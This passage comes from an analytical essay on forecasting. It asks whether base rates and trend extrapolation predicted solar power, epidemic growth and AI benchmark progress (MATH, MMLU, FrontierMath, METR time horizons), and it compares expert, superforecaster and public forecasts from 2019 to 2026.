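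The IEA has a much better record on total energy demand, which its outlooks from 1993 to 2022 projected largely accurately, according to a study described in pv magazine. Its methods worked well for this slow-moving total but badly for one fast-growing part of it. More recently, the IEA has had to revise downward rather than upward. It cut its forecast for renewable growth between 2025 and 2030 by 5%, mainly because of policy changes in the United States and China, according to its *Renewables’ global growth, driven by solar PV, remains strong amid rising headwinds*.

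Scenarios for solar costs may still be too cautious. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares trend-based forecasts with the scenarios in the UN climate panel's database. Solar costs are higher in 85% of the scenarios than in the median trend forecast, while for wind the two agree well. It is too early to know which is right because most of the forecast period is still ahead.

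### COVID-19 and the limits of an exponential

The same problem appears within weeks in an epidemic. *Intuition and exponential growth* describes an experiment in which people estimated how many cases of a disease there would be if infections grew by 26% a day. The median estimate was 15,000, and the correct answer was 999,253. The correct answers imply a start of 974 cases and a period of 30 days, so the median person answered as if growth were about 9.5% a day. The median was 256,000 among people who were told that cases doubled every three days, which is nearly the same rate.

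Slower growth reduced the error but did not remove it. At 9% a day, the median estimate was 5,000 cases against a true figure of 12,923. Only people who were told about slow growth as a doubling time of eight days came close, with a median estimate of 15,000 against a true figure of 13,105. Knowing about the bias did little to prevent it. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* found that more than 80% of people expected others to underestimate the number of cases, yet they underestimated it themselves.

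In mid-March 2020, Americans mistakenly perceived the growth of the coronavirus epidemic as largely linear, according to *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*. In an experiment that month, described in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, researchers told some participants that US cases were doubling every three days and that many people forget this. The reminder changed how participants thought case numbers would develop.

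All these participants were members of the public, so the results concern untrained intuition, not the forecasts of epidemiologists or superforecasters. They do show how large an error a low growth estimate can cause over a month. Over two months, the danger is overprediction. From 974 cases, growth of 26% a day would give about a million cases after 30 days and more than a billion after 60, several times the population of the United States. Growth slows before then because people change their behaviour, governments intervene and the virus runs out of people to infect. A forecaster therefore had to extrapolate exponential growth for a few weeks and then stop, and nothing in the early case counts showed when.

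### Hydrogen and air capture

The XPT's climate questions include two on which forecasters expected an acceleration that did not happen. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, green hydrogen cost two-thirds more in 2024 than the superforecasters had expected, and more than twice what the experts had expected. Direct air capture, which uses machines to remove carbon dioxide from the air, captured about a thirtieth as much as the superforecasters' median forecast and a sixtieth as much as the experts'.

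Both technologies could easily have grown as solar power did. A forecaster who had concluded from the IEA's record that official clean energy forecasts are too cautious would have had a reason to predict rapid growth, and would have been wrong. Predicting no change or a slow trend would presumably have been more accurate, although the published results do not report the simple algorithms' performance for each question.

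### Choosing cases after the outcome

Critics who cite solar power and AI benchmarks together are relying on a biased sample, because people remember these fields for growing faster than experts expected. Direct air capture gets much less attention as a forecasting failure, and the many technologies that grew about as fast as expected get none.

Judging a forecaster only on the technologies that advanced most can make unbiased forecasts look too low. Suppose a forecaster predicts a gain of 10 points for each of 1,000 technologies, and the actual gains are normally distributed with a mean of exactly 10 and a standard deviation of 5. The forecasts are unbiased, but the 100 technologies that gained the most gained 18.8 points on average, and every forecast for them was too low. The 100 that gained the least averaged 1.2 points, and a critic who studied only those would conclude that the same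 forecaster was far too optimistic.

This objection applies fully to solar power but only partly to the AI contests. Steinhardt's group chose its benchmarks in 2021 and the XPT's organizers chose theirs in 2022, before anyone knew the scores, so nobody picked the questions for their surprising answers. Selection happens afterwards, when writers cite these contests because the forecasts missed, or leave out the robustness benchmark on which the Hypermind crowd guessed too high.

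Another selection effect arises because researchers design new benchmarks to be hard for current systems, so scores usually start low. If progress follows an S-curve, gains in points grow at first and shrink near the top, so a forecaster who projects past gains in points will tend to guess too low on new benchmarks and too high on old ones. This bias depends only on the score at the time of the forecast, so forecasters can correct for it in advance, for instance by working in log-odds.

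A fair test of the fifth premise would need a list of fields chosen by a rule before the outcomes were known. A researcher could then separate the fields that were already accelerating when the forecasters made their predictions, since the forecasters could have identified them too. The forecasters would have to record their methods, and the scoring would have to penalize forecasts that were too high as much as those that were too low. The M competitions meet most of these conditions and their results favour damping trends, but they mainly cover ordinary business and economic series and include few fast-growing technologies.

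The test would also need many fields, because one surprise can affect several questions in the same field. With 20 independent fields, an unbiased forecaster would guess too low in 15 or more about 2% of the time, so that result would be good evidence of a general bias. The XPT's resolved questions cover only a handful of fields, and in the two with the clearest errors, AI and climate technology, forecasters missed in opposite directions. Its next questions resolve in 2030 and include hydrogen costs, air capture and the share of electricity from solar and wind.

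## Which historical record would have given a better forecast?

Defenders of base rates can admit that the 2021 forecasts for MATH were poor and blame the choice of historical record. In their view, a better record was already public when the Hypermind contest opened, and a forecaster who started from it would have expected a score near 50% in June 2022 instead of 12.7%. If so, the fourth premise is false, because starting from a reasonable base rate would have avoided the error.

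A forecaster in August 2021 could have looked at past scores on MATH, how accuracy on MATH rose with model size, early gains on other new benchmarks, or how long models took to reach human level on older benchmarks. Scores on MATH had not changed since the test came out, so that record gives a forecast of 6.9%, while the others give very different forecasts.

### The trend with model size

Hendrycks and colleagues based their estimate of 10^35 parameters on a narrow range of model sizes. They gave GPT-2 models of four sizes extra mathematical training. The smallest scored 5.4%, and the largest, with 15 times as many parameters, scored 6.9%, a gain of about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, reaching 40% would take another 26 tenfold increases, and multiplying the largest model's 1.5 billion parameters by 10^26 gives about 10^35.

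The same line gives a forecast for 2022. PaLM, the Google language model that Minerva was developed from, has 540 billion parameters, 360 times as many as the largest GPT-2. The line gives 10.2% for a model of that size and 11.5% for one ten times larger.

The crowd's forecast was quite good as a prediction about bigger models. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM on MATH and got 8.8%. They then trained it further on 26 billion tokens, mostly from mathematical web pages and scientific papers, keeping the formulas that earlier data collection had often thrown away. The resulting model, Minerva, scored 33.6%, or 50.3% with majority voting. The smallest Minerva, with about a sixtieth of PaLM's parameters, scored 14.1%, or 25.4% with voting, which is twice the crowd's forecast.

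Hendrycks and colleagues were right that increasing model size alone would not be enough. A forecaster's only mistake was to conclude that nobody would soon find another way to raise scores. Their paper had already reported that pretraining on mathematics exercises helped about as much as a 130-fold increase in parameters. This was the right kind of improvement, but at 1.3 points per tenfold increase it was worth less than 3 points, so a forecaster could not have told from it how large the later gains would be.

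### LAMBADA's first four months

The strongest example in defence of base rates is a reading test called LAMBADA. Each item is a passage from a novel with its last word missing. People can guess the word from the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone. *The LAMBADA dataset* introduced the test in June 2016 with a top score of 7.3%, almost the same as MATH's starting score. Four months later, *Broad Context Language Modeling as Reading Comprehension* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2016) reached 49.0%.

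If MATH had made the same jump as LAMBADA, its score would have risen to between 46% and 51%. Multiplying the score by the same factor gives 46%, adding the same number of points gives 49%, and closing the same share of the gap to human level gives 51%, taking human level as 86% on LAMBADA and 90% on MATH. The choice of unit mattered a lot for extrapolating a short record, but it hardly matters here because the two tests started from nearly the same score.

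The two jumps had different causes, despite the striking match with Minerva's 50.3%. The 7.3% was the score for picking a random capitalized word from the passage, which occasionally works because many of the missing words are names. The language models in the original paper scored between 0% and 0.1%, partly because the test's creators had chosen passages that simple language models got wrong.

Chu and colleagues noticed that the missing word appears earlier in the passage 83% of the time. They therefore treated the test as reading comprehension, limited their models to words already in the passage, and built 1.8 million training examples of that kind. Even a crude rule, choosing the passage's most frequent word after excluding common ones like "the", scored 11.7%. Much of the gain came from a better approach to the test. MATH has no comparable shortcut, but Minerva's gain also came largely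 from approaches nobody had tried on it at that scale.

Progress on LAMBADA then slowed. *Attending to Entities for Better Text Understanding* (2019) gives the 2019 record as 63.24%, set by the largest GPT-2, a gain of about 6 points a year since October 2016. A second jump came in May 2020, when GPT-3 raised the record from 68.0% to 86.4%, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Some of that gain may be memorization. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) cites an estimate by GPT-3's developers that 57% of the test examples were in GPT-3's training data.

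Even a forecaster who had found the right benchmark, LAMBADA, would therefore have had to decide which part of its history to use. A forecast based on its first four months would be about 49% for MATH. But models took almost four years to reach human level on LAMBADA, and a straight line from 6.9% to 90% over four years gives only 34% by June 2022.

### Years to human level

In April 2021, four months before the Hypermind contest, *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) charted how quickly AI systems had caught up with people on well-known benchmarks. According to the paper, this used to take decades but now routinely took just a few years. Slides by Potts (2021) label the six benchmarks: MNIST (handwritten digits), Switchboard (speech), ImageNet (pictures), two versions of the reading test SQuAD, and GLUE (a collection of language tasks). Meta AI's *Dynabench rethinking AI benchmarking*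 puts the time to human level at about 18 years for MNIST, six for ImageNet and one for GLUE.

A straight line from MATH's 6.9% in March 2021 to the gold medallist's 90% can turn these lifetimes into forecasts. The table compares these forecasts with those from the other records.

| Record | Implied MATH score in June 2022 |
|---|---|
| MATH's own scores up to August 2021 | 6.9% |
| Trend with model size, for 540 billion parameters | 10% |
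| Human level in 18 years, as on MNIST | 13% |
| Human level in six years, as on ImageNet | 25% |
| LAMBADA's gain in its first four months | 49% |
| Human level in one year, as on GLUE | 90% |
| *Hypermind crowd's forecast* | *12.7%* |
| *Result* | *50.3%* |

The crowd's forecast for 2022 was almost exactly what MNIST's lifetime implies. Its forecast of 52% for 2025 implies human level in about eight years, somewhat slower than ImageNet. There is no sign that the crowd calculated either number this way. But MATH is a language test, and models had reached human level on all the recent language tests on the chart much faster than either forecast implies.

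The chart has a strong selection effect, because it shows popular benchmarks, most of which AI systems had already beaten. The same paper describes one they had not beaten, Adversarial NLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. People wrote its items to fool the models of the time. The best systems could not exceed 50% on its later rounds, where guessing gets about 33%, and GPT-3 did barely better than guessing. The chart also sets every benchmark's starting score to the same level, so readers cannot see which tests started close to human performance and which started near zero, as MATH did.

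A larger sample of benchmarks would have helped. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) describes three common patterns: steady growth, stagnation, and stagnation followed by a burst. MATH followed the third. It also reports that many new language benchmarks had moved quickly towards saturation, the point where scores have little room left to rise. The paper came out in March 2022, too late for the contest, though much of the underlying data was already public.

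A benchmark's age seems worth taking into account. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, found that older ones were more saturated on average. A benchmark's citation count made no significant difference once the study controlled for age.

### Steinhardt's forecasts for June 2023

In July 2022, after the first-year results, Steinhardt and his research group spent an hour combining several records to predict the MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* gives the full reasoning.

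For MATH, he first projected a score of 85% by extending the past rate of progress. He put that rate at 2.9 points a month, which was slightly too high, since scores had risen 43.4 points in almost 16 months. He then looked at the Dynabench chart, where large early gains were often followed by slower ones. On another benchmark he considered, scores had risen from 67% to 86% within two months but took four more to pass 90%. He guessed that progress on MATH would slow to 60% of its earlier rate, which gave a score of 71%.

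Separately, he listed what developers could still improve:

- A better way than majority voting to choose among a model's solutions could easily add 8 points, and perhaps as many as 25. With 256 attempts, a mid-sized Minerva found the right answer to at least 68% of the problems, but voting picked it for only 43%.
- Training on more mathematical text might add about 5 points.
- Better step-by-step reasoning might add 3 to 5 points, and possibly 10.
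- Training the underlying model on more text for its size, as DeepMind had done with Chinchilla, might add 4.
- A larger model might add a couple of points.

He did not expect all of these to happen. His median gain, if a large laboratory tried, was 21 points, which again gave 71%.

He also used a more traditional base rate. Six language models had set broad new records since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such models arrive at random at that rate, the chance of a year without one is 18%. Allowing for papers aimed at mathematics, he put the chance of no significant progress on MATH at 12%. Finally, he moved his median from 71% to 73% because the Metaculus crowd forecast 74%.

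The result was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast. The score rose by about 1.6 points a month from June 2022 to June 2023, compared with 2.7 before. His guess that progress would continue at 60% of the earlier rate was almost exactly right.

In *AI forecasting two years in*, he estimates where the gain came from. He credits about 8 points to training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions, 5 to a larger model, 4 to a better balance between model size and training text, and 2 to more training text overall. He subtracts a point because the developers used less specialized mathematical text than Google had for Minerva. Most of these sources were on his list, but he had overlooked the growth in training data and the possibility that a new model might be worse in some respects. He had also expected better reasoning to come from better prompts, but it probably came from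 training. Developers did find a better method than voting, but the contest's rules excluded it.

On MMLU, the historical record gave a better forecast than the list. Scores had risen by about 1.2 points a month, and continuing that trend from Chinchilla's 67.5% gives 82%. The actual result was 86.4%. Hypermind's median forecast of 72.5% implied that progress would slow to about a third of its previous rate. Continuing the trend would have reduced the error from 14 points to between 4 and 5.

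Steinhardt's forecast based on specific improvements was only 79%. His trend forecast was higher, at 85%, because he assumed progress would continue at 75% of its past rate and added that gain to 74.2%, the score he had calculated for a model combining the strengths of Chinchilla and Minerva. Adding the same gain to the actual record of 67.5% would have given 78%. The result fell at the 66th percentile of his forecast, which had a median of 82%, even though progress had sped up to about 130% of its previous rate instead of slowing. GPT-4 set the record through general improvements, as he had expected, and without the advance in looking up outside information that he had given a 20% chance.

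Steinhardt judged the Metaculus crowd slightly better than himself, because it had expected slightly faster progress on both tests and his error on MMLU was the more serious one. The difference means little, since there were only two results and he had adjusted his MATH forecast towards the crowd's. These forecasts also don't show what forecasters could have predicted in 2021, because Steinhardt already knew about Minerva and Chinchilla. But they do show that past trends can support good forecasts of AI benchmarks when the forecaster also asks why the trend might change.

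### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the Olympiad

There was almost no historical record from which to forecast whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, had been arguing about whether AI progress would be smooth or sudden, and they chose this question because they disagreed on it. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, which Christiano published in 2022, gives his probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%.

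AI systems reached gold in 2025, which both had thought unlikely, though Yudkowsky gave it at least twice the probability that Christiano did. Christiano had proposed scoring the disagreement in bits, where one bit is a factor of two. Yudkowsky would gain one bit if an AI won gold, and Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit if none did, because his 92% for that outcome was only slightly more than Yudkowsky's 84%. Later in 2022, the XPT's superforecasters gave AI gold a 2.3% chance, and its AI experts gave it 8.6%.

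This does not clearly show that reasoning from models of AI works better than reasoning from history. Christiano wrote at the time that the question tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, not his ideas about extrapolation, since there was "~no trend to extrapolate". Yudkowsky had spent less time on his number and had said he would need to look into it further.

Christiano used a different kind of history. He looked up past Olympiad problems and medal thresholds, and found that some problems were almost mechanical, that four solutions out of six were sometimes enough for gold, and that AI systems would have four yearly contests in which to get lucky. He had been sceptical, but this raised his probability considerably, although he gave only a 4% chance to an AI system solving the hardest problem in any of those years. He also needed some knowledge of mathematics to see which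 of the past problems would be easy for a machine.

### Did the base rate do the work?

Critics can say the same of MATH. To start from LAMBADA in 2021, a forecaster had to prefer a five-year-old word-guessing test to a recent trend with model size that MATH's creators, Hendrycks and colleagues, had measured on MATH itself. The usual advice to choose close comparisons seemed to favor that trend. Hendrycks and colleagues had also written that MATH was unlike most other text-based tests, on which bigger models were making fast progress. A forecaster needed a reason to set that warning aside, such as knowing how few methods researchers had tried, and the forecast would then have rested on that knowledge rather than on the base rate.

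People also chose LAMBADA as a comparison partly with hindsight. They brought it up after the MATH result was known, when anyone could search dozens of benchmarks for one that had jumped to about 50%.

A generalist could still have found some of the necessary knowledge. Kiela and colleagues recalled that GLUE's creators had considered their test beyond the methods of the time, and that it had saturated within a year. LAMBADA's creators were more careful, writing that they would be surprised if minor changes to their models produced human-level performance. They were right, but the score still rose by more than 40 points in four months. A forecaster who had read both papers would have known that a benchmark's creators can be justifiably pessimistic about current methods and still be a poor guide to next year's score.

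A forecaster could also have combined several records. The simple average of the six forecasts in the table is 32%, which would have halved the crowd's error but still been too low. Their median is only 19%. Both figures depend on which records the forecaster includes, so averaging still requires judgment. Without LAMBADA and GLUE, the average falls to 14%, and adding more recent language tests would raise it.

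The spread between the records is more useful, because a forecaster could see it without knowing which record was right. Suppose someone in 2021 had put 70% of their probability on scores below 20% and spread the other 30% evenly between 20% and 80%, to allow for a jump like the ones on GLUE and LAMBADA. Their median could still have been the crowd's 12.7%, but they would have given a 15% chance to a score of at least 50.3%, while the crowd gave it almost none.

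The critics are therefore right that no simple rule would have led a generalist to 50%, and that someone who followed the method carefully would probably still have guessed too low. But the fourth premise is too strong, because reasonable records did support much higher forecasts, and the differences between the records were alone a good reason for a wide forecast. A wider forecast would also have been only a little worse if MATH had stayed near 7%, because it would still have given low scores 70% of the probability instead of nearly all of it.

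## Other forecasts of AI progress, from 2019 to 2026

The Hypermind contest and the XPT together covered only six tests, and a few language models set most of the records. Forecasters have answered more than a hundred other questions about AI progress since 2019. They again tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks, but they often overestimated it on other measures, as the Hypermind crowd had on adversarial robustness.

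### The Metaculus questions of 2019

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus and offered prize money for good forecasts. Some were about benchmark scores and others about computing hardware, the number of new research papers, or economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. The answers were due between six months and more than six years later.

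A review of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, published in July 2021, found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected too much progress. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, describes that review and examines the 69 commissioned questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Together, the results of those 69 questions showed no evidence of bias in either direction.

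Prieto found different results for the four kinds of question. AI systems scored higher on benchmarks than the crowd expected, while computing hardware and the number of papers grew less than it expected. Economic indicators were also slightly lower than expected, but the difference could be due to chance. The forecasts therefore appeared unbiased overall partly because errors in opposite directions offset each other.

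This counts against the view that forecasters generally stay too close to past rates. The same crowd, on the same platform and in the same years, expected too little growth in one set of series and too much in others. When it expected too much, it was often badly wrong, with results more likely to fall below the 10th percentile of its forecasts than between the 10th and the 50th. Prieto doubts that the hardware and paper counts are good measures of AI progress. The hardware questions included a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends on conference deadlines. But the forecasts on these questions still show how this crowd predicted growth.

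The crowd was not very accurate, despite the prizes. Its average score on these questions was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. Spreading probability evenly over the permitted range scores zero, and about 30% of the crowd's forecasts scored lower than that. The biggest misses were not due to accidents of timing, such as Minerva's release on the day of the deadline. Forecasters did better in a smaller series from late 2019 and early 2020, whose participants included top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts. Their forecasts on its 34 resolved questions show no bias, but there are too few questions to check benchmarks separately.

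Most of these questions resolved before or very soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, so they are little evidence of how well forecasters have done since.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, invited its readers to forecast AI progress during 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 people. They were an unusual group. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less.

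Five of the questions were about benchmarks. RE-Bench consists of machine-learning research problems, scored so that the human expert baseline is 1. SWE-bench Verified uses real software bugs, OSWorld uses everyday computer tasks, Cybench uses problems from cybersecurity competitions, and FrontierMath uses very hard math problems whose answers a computer can check. The survey also covered the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the share of Americans who would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem.

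| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Respondents' 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| Revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
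| Public concern | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73% |

Some entries in the table have two starting values because OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger model, while people were still answering. The OSWorld coverage is probably a little too high, because Epoch AI later raised the result from 66.3% to 72.6%.

Four of the five benchmark results were above the median forecast, but two only barely. Even if the questions were independent, four or more of five results would land above an unbiased group's median about 19% of the time. The 80% intervals were about right for most benchmarks, though only about a third of respondents gave any.

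The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. Before o3, the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result. After o3 raised the record from 2% to about 25%, the median rose to about 10% above the eventual result. The overall median of 40% combines forecasts from people who expected too little with forecasts from people who overreacted to o3. Epoch AI's reviewer also overreacted, expecting a score well above 50%.

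On Cybench, some of the people who explained low forecasts argued that the problems were hard and did not extrapolate the benchmark's trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, because success at hacking would bring unwelcome scrutiny. Neither group's low forecasts came from a historical rate.

The revenue forecast missed by more, and here many respondents did extrapolate, typically writing that revenue would double or triple in a year. Their starting figure was also out of date, since part of it dated from August 2024. The true rate at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to reach 3.4 times the starting figure, and 3.4 times $6.4 billion is about $22 billion, so the outdated figure could account for about 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was 4.8-fold. This is a fairly clear case of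 people relying on a past growth rate and forecasting too low because growth sped up.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected them later, but their forecasts were not significantly more accurate. AI Digest has opened a similar survey for 2026.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Most of the people who answered AI Digest's survey already expected fast progress. For a broader group, the best source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. It regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) has answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Fewer than ten AI experts answered some XPT questions, so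 LEAP's medians depend much less on any one person's answer, though many of its experts do not work on AI systems themselves.

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

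The test set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment. The best models had each solved one of them when the panel made its forecasts, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecasts were equivalent to two problems solved in 2026 and five by 2030. A model able to solve 14% of such problems would solve five or more out of 15 by luck about one time in 20. Since developers release many models and only the best result counts, luck could explain a good part of the jump to 33%. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports a later record of 53%, or eight problems, and dates it to the end of 2025. Luck could hardly explain that record, since a model able to solve 14% of such problems would reach it less than once in 2,000 attempts.

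Todd, a member of the panel, gives a similar account of FrontierMath. Todd forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI systems had already passed 40% by the end of 2025, and they reached 94% in September 2026. The median forecast of AI Digest's readers was 40% for the end of 2025, so forecasts on this question depended heavily on who was asked.

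The panel also gave the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a million-dollar prize. The median expert said 60%, a quarter of the experts said at least 81%, and another quarter said 30% or less, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In September 2026, about a year after the survey, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

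The solution was surprising mainly for how early it came. If the yearly chance is constant, a 60% chance over 15 years is about 6% a year, so a solution within the first year was unlikely on that view. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. Todd also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054.

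The superforecasters underestimated revenue, as respondents to the AI Digest survey had. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning at a yearly rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, that experts did somewhat better, and that the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. But a scorecard from October 2026 is biased toward finding that forecasts were too low. Record scores cannot fall, so a year-end forecast can be proved too low before the year is over, but not too high. For example, Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may still prove too high. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress, has already proved too fast overall, with events moving at 70% to 90% of its pace. But its forecast of $38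 billion in revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026 was too low, since Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

### Forecasts of METR's time horizon

Percentage scores on a benchmark cannot exceed 100%, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure with no upper limit. It times skilled people on software tasks and then finds the length of task at which an AI agent succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the growth of these time horizons as exponential. Forecasters who extrapolate this growth have had to choose between two rates, because the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 but about every four months from 2024 onwards.

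LEAP's panel forecast the 80% horizon in April and May 2026, when the record stood at 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these medians:

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year the horizon reaches eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

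On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. That was slightly below the experts' and superforecasters' median forecasts, with more than seven months left in the forecast period.

The panel's median forecasts for the end of 2026 almost exactly match the slower trend, which is based on a longer historical record, though the panel may not have done this calculation. Doubling every seven months from 1.5 hours on 20 April gives 3.5 hours by 31 December. The faster, more recent trend gives 6.7 hours, close to the six hours that Todd forecast.

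Its forecasts for eight-hour tasks were later than either trend implied. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months, it would reach eight hours in September 2027. If each median is taken as the end of the year, the superforecasters' date implies a doubling time of about 13 months and the experts' about 23 months, so both groups expected the trend to slow a great deal.

Ajeya Cotra soon came to think her January 2026 forecasts were too low, and she has explained how she made one of them. The best 50% horizon was then about five hours. Her rule of thumb of two doublings a year gave 20 hours by December, which she raised to 24 because growth might have sped up. Her 80th percentile was 40 hours. The growth rate since 2024 would have given 43 hours, and the rate during 2025 alone would have given 54. By late February, METR had tested a model with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with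 an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. Cotra concluded that she should have used one year of history instead of seven.

In early March she revised her guess, predicting that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon would reach about 52 hours by the end of December at that pace. On these figures, her January forecast was too low and her March guess is likely to be too high. The comparison is loose, because METR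 has added much longer tasks and had considered its older measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, gave a specific reason to expect a slowdown. It calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a large share of computing budgets. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, so METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

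Equal multiples of the time horizon are not equally hard to achieve, which complicates any extrapolation. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Forecasters whose historical data included the easier gain had good reason to expect slower growth afterwards, but this finding became public only in October 2026, and growth had stayed fast anyway.

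### Forecasts about biological risk

Forecasters have also underestimated AI on measures other than test scores. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a study of how large language models might affect biological risk. According to Epoch AI, superforecasters and biology experts both drastically underestimated how much help the models could give. The biologists made this error despite knowing their subject, as did the AI researchers who were surprised by progress in mathematics.

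Respondents to the AI Digest survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, and OpenAI did. A model gets the high rating if it helps an expert create a new kind of threat or gives meaningful help to someone with basic training. Many forecasters argued that models would not invent new kinds of threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. They also did not expect models to give non-experts meaningful help, but GPT-5.2 seems to have done so.

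Epoch AI considers this underestimate of the models' biological abilities the main reason for the miss. The question also resolved on OpenAI's own assessment of its models, so forecasters had to predict how cautious the company would be. Outcomes given a 30% chance also happen fairly often. The median forecasts were 60% for the cybersecurity rating and 65% for the rating of models' ability to act on their own, and OpenAI raised both ratings.

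### Are superforecasters still the more cautious group?

In 2022, the XPT's superforecasters gave AI progress a lower probability than its AI experts did on all four benchmark questions. The two groups' forecasts have since moved closer together, and on several questions the superforecasters now expect more progress than the experts do.

| Question | Year of forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
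|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI progress speeds up threefold by 2029 | 2025 | 20% | 8% |
| AI's expected impact by 2040, on a ten-point scale | 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 |
| The same, from the same people | 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 |
| Year AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2026 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Year of artificial general intelligence, if it comes before 2100 | 2026 | 2050 | 2047 |
| Chance of a major harm event caused by AI by 2050 | 2026 | 62% | 70% |

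The figures for expected impact are the most informative because they compare the same 264 people at two dates. In nine months, the gap between the superforecasters and the experts fell from 0.36 to 0.17 points, as the superforecasters raised their estimate about twice as much as the experts did. The scale, devised by Nate Silver, puts credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. On the other questions, the differences between the groups are small compared with the disagreement within each group.

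At the end of 2025, superforecasters and experts still gave similar forecasts on most LEAP questions, and where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress. The change is therefore recent. One likely reason is that a lot happened in between, and good forecasters should update on strong evidence. In a 2025 pilot study with only eight experts and ten superforecasters, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked how participants' forecasts would change if AI outdid human researchers on month-long projects. The superforecasters raised their probability of a threefold speed-up from 8% to 18%, while the experts stayed close to 20%.

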